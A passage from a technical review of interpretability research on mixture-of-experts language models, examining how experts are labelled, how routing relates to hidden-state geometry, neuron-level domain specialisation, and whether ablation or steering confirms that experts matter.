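But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, and the others contribute nothing. An expert's place in the top eight therefore shows little more than that the router selected it and that it didn't work against the target. In control sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. If the router chose experts uniformly at random, it would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time. So the test supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert runs. It is weaker evidence of what would happen without the expert, because the researchers didn't remove or change any experts.

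Their evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects has a similar weakness. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late OLMoE layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters. But splitting a cluster can't lower this divergence, so finer clusters would normally give higher scores anyway.

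### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubt that experts have jobs that people can easily describe. A linear router gives similar logits to similar inputs, so specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states. For two tokens with router inputs $u_a$ and $u_b$, they prove that

$$\lVert W(u_a-u_b)\rVert \le \lVert W\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(u_a-u_b)\rVert + \lVert W(I-\Pi)(u_a-u_b)\rVert$$

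where $\Pi$ projects onto the main directions in which the inputs vary. The last term is small if the inputs vary little in other directions, so two inputs that are close in the main directions must have similar logits.

In measurements on five models, tokens with similar inputs had similar router logits, but tokens with different inputs sometimes did too. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use. The results support "sufficient", except near the selection cutoff, but not "necessary", because inputs that differ only in the router's null space get the same logits.

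Training can also affect what the router responds to. Suppose every input is a shared vector $\mu$ plus a part specific to the token. If $\mu$ raises some logits more than others, it shifts all tokens towards the same experts. A training penalty on uneven expert use therefore pushes the router to give $\mu$ the same effect on every logit, so that $\mu$ doesn't affect routing. Signs of this appeared in gpt-oss-20b but not in two models trained without the penalty. Those two also used a different optimiser, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

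Wang and colleagues then give examples of routing that is hard to interpret. They ran solutions to 30 competition maths questions, written by 60 different models, through three MoE models. Solutions to the same question by two different writing models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different questions by one writing model. The writing model's style apparently affects routing as much as the question does. But every text was competition maths, so the test can't show whether experts separate maths from law.

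Labeling experts from prompts alone can be misleading. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. Keeping only the 12 of 32 experts used most on a single paragraph, in each of the last two layers, raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but by much more once the text included the model's answers. The researchers didn't find a comparable collapse onto a few experts in an ERNIE model without reasoning training, so this isn't a general property of MoE models.

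The geometric account is compatible with meaningful specialisation, because hidden states encode subject and syntax, among other things. It explains how tokens reach an expert, but not what the expert does with them.

### One expert, many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert serves a collection of narrow, unrelated features. They expect this because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, and because balancing expert use within small training batches spreads the tokens of one topic over many experts.

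One test of whether each expert covers a single topic used the 20 SAE latents that best predicted when that expert would run. All the latents were sorted into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their descriptions, so a single-topic expert's latents should fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random latents. Experts are therefore varied, but less than they would be by chance. One cluster is a strict standard, since an expert for programming in general could easily span several.

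Their method, RouterInterp, builds a description from such latents in four steps:

1. For each token, compute $m_i = z_i - \tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts. The router selects expert $i$ when $m_i$ is positive. In the toy layer from the first section, $m$ is +0.1 for expert 2 and −0.1 for expert 3.
2. Use the gradient of $m_i$ to estimate how much each active latent helps to select the expert.
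3. Keep the 45 latents that help most on tokens routed to the expert, compared with other tokens. Each latent can belong to only one expert.
4. For each latent, show a language model passages where it was active and the expert ran, and others where it was active but the expert didn't run. Ask for one description that covers all the latents.

A second language model then used the description to predict whether the expert ran in each of 100 passages. The expert actually ran in 15 of them. The table shows average F1 scores.

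| Description based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest gate weight times output (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Passages with the highest gate weight | 0.42 | not reported |
| SAE latents (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp scores about 65% higher than the token lists. The conference abstract by Lasy and colleagues gives an earlier figure of 57%. The descriptions are still far from complete. In one version with an average F1 of 0.495, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages it flagged were false positives.

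Herbst and colleagues' own scores were higher partly because of the share of positive examples (see the previous section) and partly because they tested on the passages with the expert's largest outputs. Suppose 30% of an expert's tokens are C preprocessor directives, 20% are spices and the rest are mixed, and its largest outputs are all on the directives. The label "C directives" would score very well on the passages with the largest outputs. Across all the expert's tokens it would miss 70%, so even with no false positives its F1 would be only 0.46. In the retest on OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

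Zhuo and colleagues found more coherent experts by examining their outputs instead of their inputs. For each expert in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they collected the layer-output latents to which it contributed at least a 20% share, as described in the previous section. For one expert, 86.7% of these latents concerned Java, compared with 1.9% for the other experts. For an arithmetic expert, the figures were 59.1% and 6.7%. Between 38% and 41% of expert pairs had no such latents in common. But the Java and arithmetic experts are selected examples, and the 20% threshold leaves out an expert's smaller roles. Another expert was labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", which fits the idea that a single expert can have unrelated features.

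Both findings can be true, because an expert may receive many kinds of token but supply a large share of the output for only a few features. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the varied tokens an expert receives need similar transformations or different ones.

### Neurons in several experts

A subject can also depend on particular neurons spread over several experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron by how much it added to the residual stream over a set of texts:

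$$I = \lVert w\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t \bigl(g(t)\,a(t)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $g$ is its expert's gate weight, and $w$ is the vector the neuron writes. In each of six models, the top 6.25% of neurons per layer were selected for each of five domains (chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code). Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains.

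Part of the overlap could come from using the same experts. To check, the researchers kept the number of selected neurons in each expert but drew the neurons at random. The real overlap was 22–40 points higher than the random overlap, so the same neurons recur within experts. The selected neurons also tend to cluster in certain experts. For an average domain, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone, and the router used those experts more on text from that domain.

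This suggests that experts are mixed but lean towards certain subjects. However, the selected neurons depend on more than subject, since multiple-choice and free-form texts with the same kind of content shared only 35% of them on average.

Pruning gives mixed evidence on whether neurons are a better unit than whole experts. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from GLM-4.7-Flash, its average score over 11 tasks was 71.9, compared with 69.0 when they removed a quarter of the experts. But Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher when they removed half of its experts (60.8) than when they removed half of its neurons with their best neuron method (52.7).

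### Do usage statistics predict the effect of removing an expert?

Most of these studies describe when experts run or how much they write. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. They ran OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on Wikipedia text and used four statistics for each expert: how often it runs, its activation norm, its average gate weight when it runs, and the standard deviation of its activations.

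One experiment ranked the active experts at each of 200 token positions by a single statistic, removed the highest-ranked expert, then restored it and removed the lowest-ranked. If the statistic is informative, the first removal should hurt the next-token prediction more. The experiment repeated this test for four statistics at five layers in three models, giving 60 comparisons.

Each effect is given as Cohen's $d$, the average difference in loss divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Every effect was below 0.23, and none was reliably positive after correction for multiple tests. If the differences were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions.

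The researchers attribute the mixture of positive and negative effects to noise. That seems right for usage frequency and average gate weight, but activation norm had a positive effect in 14 of 15 comparisons, with an average $d$ of about 0.06. Activation norm may be slightly informative, but it is far too weak to identify the important expert at a given token.

As a control, the researchers ranked experts by their gate weight at the token being tested. This gave one significant result, a $d$ of 0.231 at OLMoE's last layer ($p = 0.0013$). The result is less secure than it looks, because a second, rank-based test gave $p = 0.019$, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. The researchers had dismissed a similar effect in Qwen, 0.222 for one of the four statistics, because it failed this second test.

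The rank correlation between the ratio of the two experts' gate weights and the difference in damage was also weak, ranging from −0.08 to 0.20 over the 15 layers. Gate weight did correlate with how much an expert writes. In Qwen, its correlation with the change in the residual stream when the expert was removed was 0.56–0.74. But that change had a correlation of only 0.08–0.39 with a measure of the expert's importance for the output.

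An expert can also look dispensable on average but be essential for a few tokens, so it may still be critical for the behaviour under study. In the experiment described earlier, removing seven of the eight active experts at OLMoE's last layer raised the median loss by less than 0.02 nats, but raised the loss by at least 2.6 nats at the worst 5% of positions.

### Domain experts and driver experts

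Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, found larger effects from changing selected experts. They distinguish domain experts, which run often and with high certainty on one kind of task, from driver experts, which affect the output most. The score for a domain expert is

$$S = (1 - H)\,A, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}[-p\ln p]$$

where $A$ is how often the expert runs and $p$ is its gate weight. To find driver experts, they perturbed the router logits and measured how far the model's output distribution moved.

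They then multiplied the chosen experts' logits by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE.

| Task | Domain experts raised | Driver experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | +2.0 | +4.0 | −6.7 | −9.6 |
| Maths | +1.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 | −6.6 |
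| General knowledge | +1.0 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Lowering driver experts did much more damage on the first two tasks, which suggests that intervening on experts is a better way to find the influential ones than measuring their usage. But Hu and colleagues compare these results with the unedited model, not with changes to the same number of random experts, so any large disturbance might have had a similar effect. The maths scores for raising domain experts and raising driver experts are identical in all three models, even though lowering them gave different scores, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

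The domain score also counts an expert that always gets a tiny gate weight as "certain", because $-p\ln p$ is small when $p$ is near 0 as well as near 1. The edit multiplies a logit by 1.2, which raises it only if it is positive. A logit of −1 falls to −1.2.

These results are consistent with the causal audit, because the audit removed one expert at one token, while Hu and colleagues changed groups of experts throughout a task. Many small effects can add up, especially if the rest of the model can't compensate for all of them at once. Given the audit, though, it is risky to call an expert important just because it runs often on a task.

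### Which unit suits which question

Each unit suits a different kind of question, and the right test depends on the unit.

| Question | Unit to start with | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the model handle one narrow concept? | Neuron | Remove the neuron on tokens with and without the concept | The concept may be spread over many neurons |
| Can a coarse edit change a behaviour? | Expert, or a group of experts | Compare with matched active experts, and measure unrelated tasks | The expert's other jobs suffer too |
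| Why did the model process this token this way? | Routed set | Run other sets of the same size on the same input | Most sets are too rare to label |
| How do routing choices across layers affect the output? | Expert path | Force the path and compare it with random ones | The effect depends on the concept and the model |

An expert is a practical unit for steering even if its label is incomplete, because steering aims to change behaviour and its side effects can be measured. But it is a poor unit for a claim such as "this is where the model stores chemistry", which needs evidence that chemistry depends on the expert and that other subjects mostly don't.

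For a single prediction, the routed set is often more informative than the individual experts in it, as patching both of Mixtral's clean experts suggested. But labelling every set is impractical when a layer has over a trillion possible sets. Paths can group related tokens, as the clusters in the previous section showed, but forcing a path changed the text much more for some concepts than for others.

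Models with equally selective routing can differ in how separate their experts' outputs are. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) compares two models in which the choice of experts is similarly informative about known causes in the data. Removing one slice of a model affected fewer causes in the model where each expert writes to its own coordinates than in the one where experts share them. Two models with similar usage counts can therefore respond differently to the same kind of edit.

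### Carrying a label to another model

Expert numbers have no shared meaning across independently trained models. Swapping experts 17 and 40, along with their router rows and any biases, leaves a model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding. Training could equally have put either expert in either position, so a label for expert 17 in one model gives no information about expert 17 in another.

A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's numbering, but the experts' roles can shift. Zhou and colleagues compared the importance of neurons and whole experts across successive versions of two model families. Between the base model and the version trained on example answers, the median rank correlation for neurons was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. For whole experts it was 0.99 and 0.91. Later stages, such as preference training, barely changed either ranking. A label from a base model is therefore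 worth rechecking on the chat model, but one from the first chat version will probably hold for later ones.

Even when a usage pattern recurs, its effects may differ. In OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, the change in the residual stream from removing an expert grew about 40-fold from the first layer to the last. Only OLMoE showed any sign that a token's gate weights predicted which expert mattered.

A small intervention on the new model can test a label before anyone relies on it:

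1. Collect tokens routed to the expert that fit the label, and others routed to it that don't.
2. Remove the expert on both sets, using the new model's own weight rule, and record the loss for each token.
3. Repeat the test with another active expert that has a similar gate weight and output size.

If the label describes what the expert contributes, removing the expert should do more damage on tokens that fit the label than on other tokens, and this gap should be larger than for the matched expert. If there is no such gap, other experts may be compensating, so patching in the expert's contribution is a useful second test. A label that fails both tests may still describe when the expert runs, but it isn't a basis for choosing an edit.
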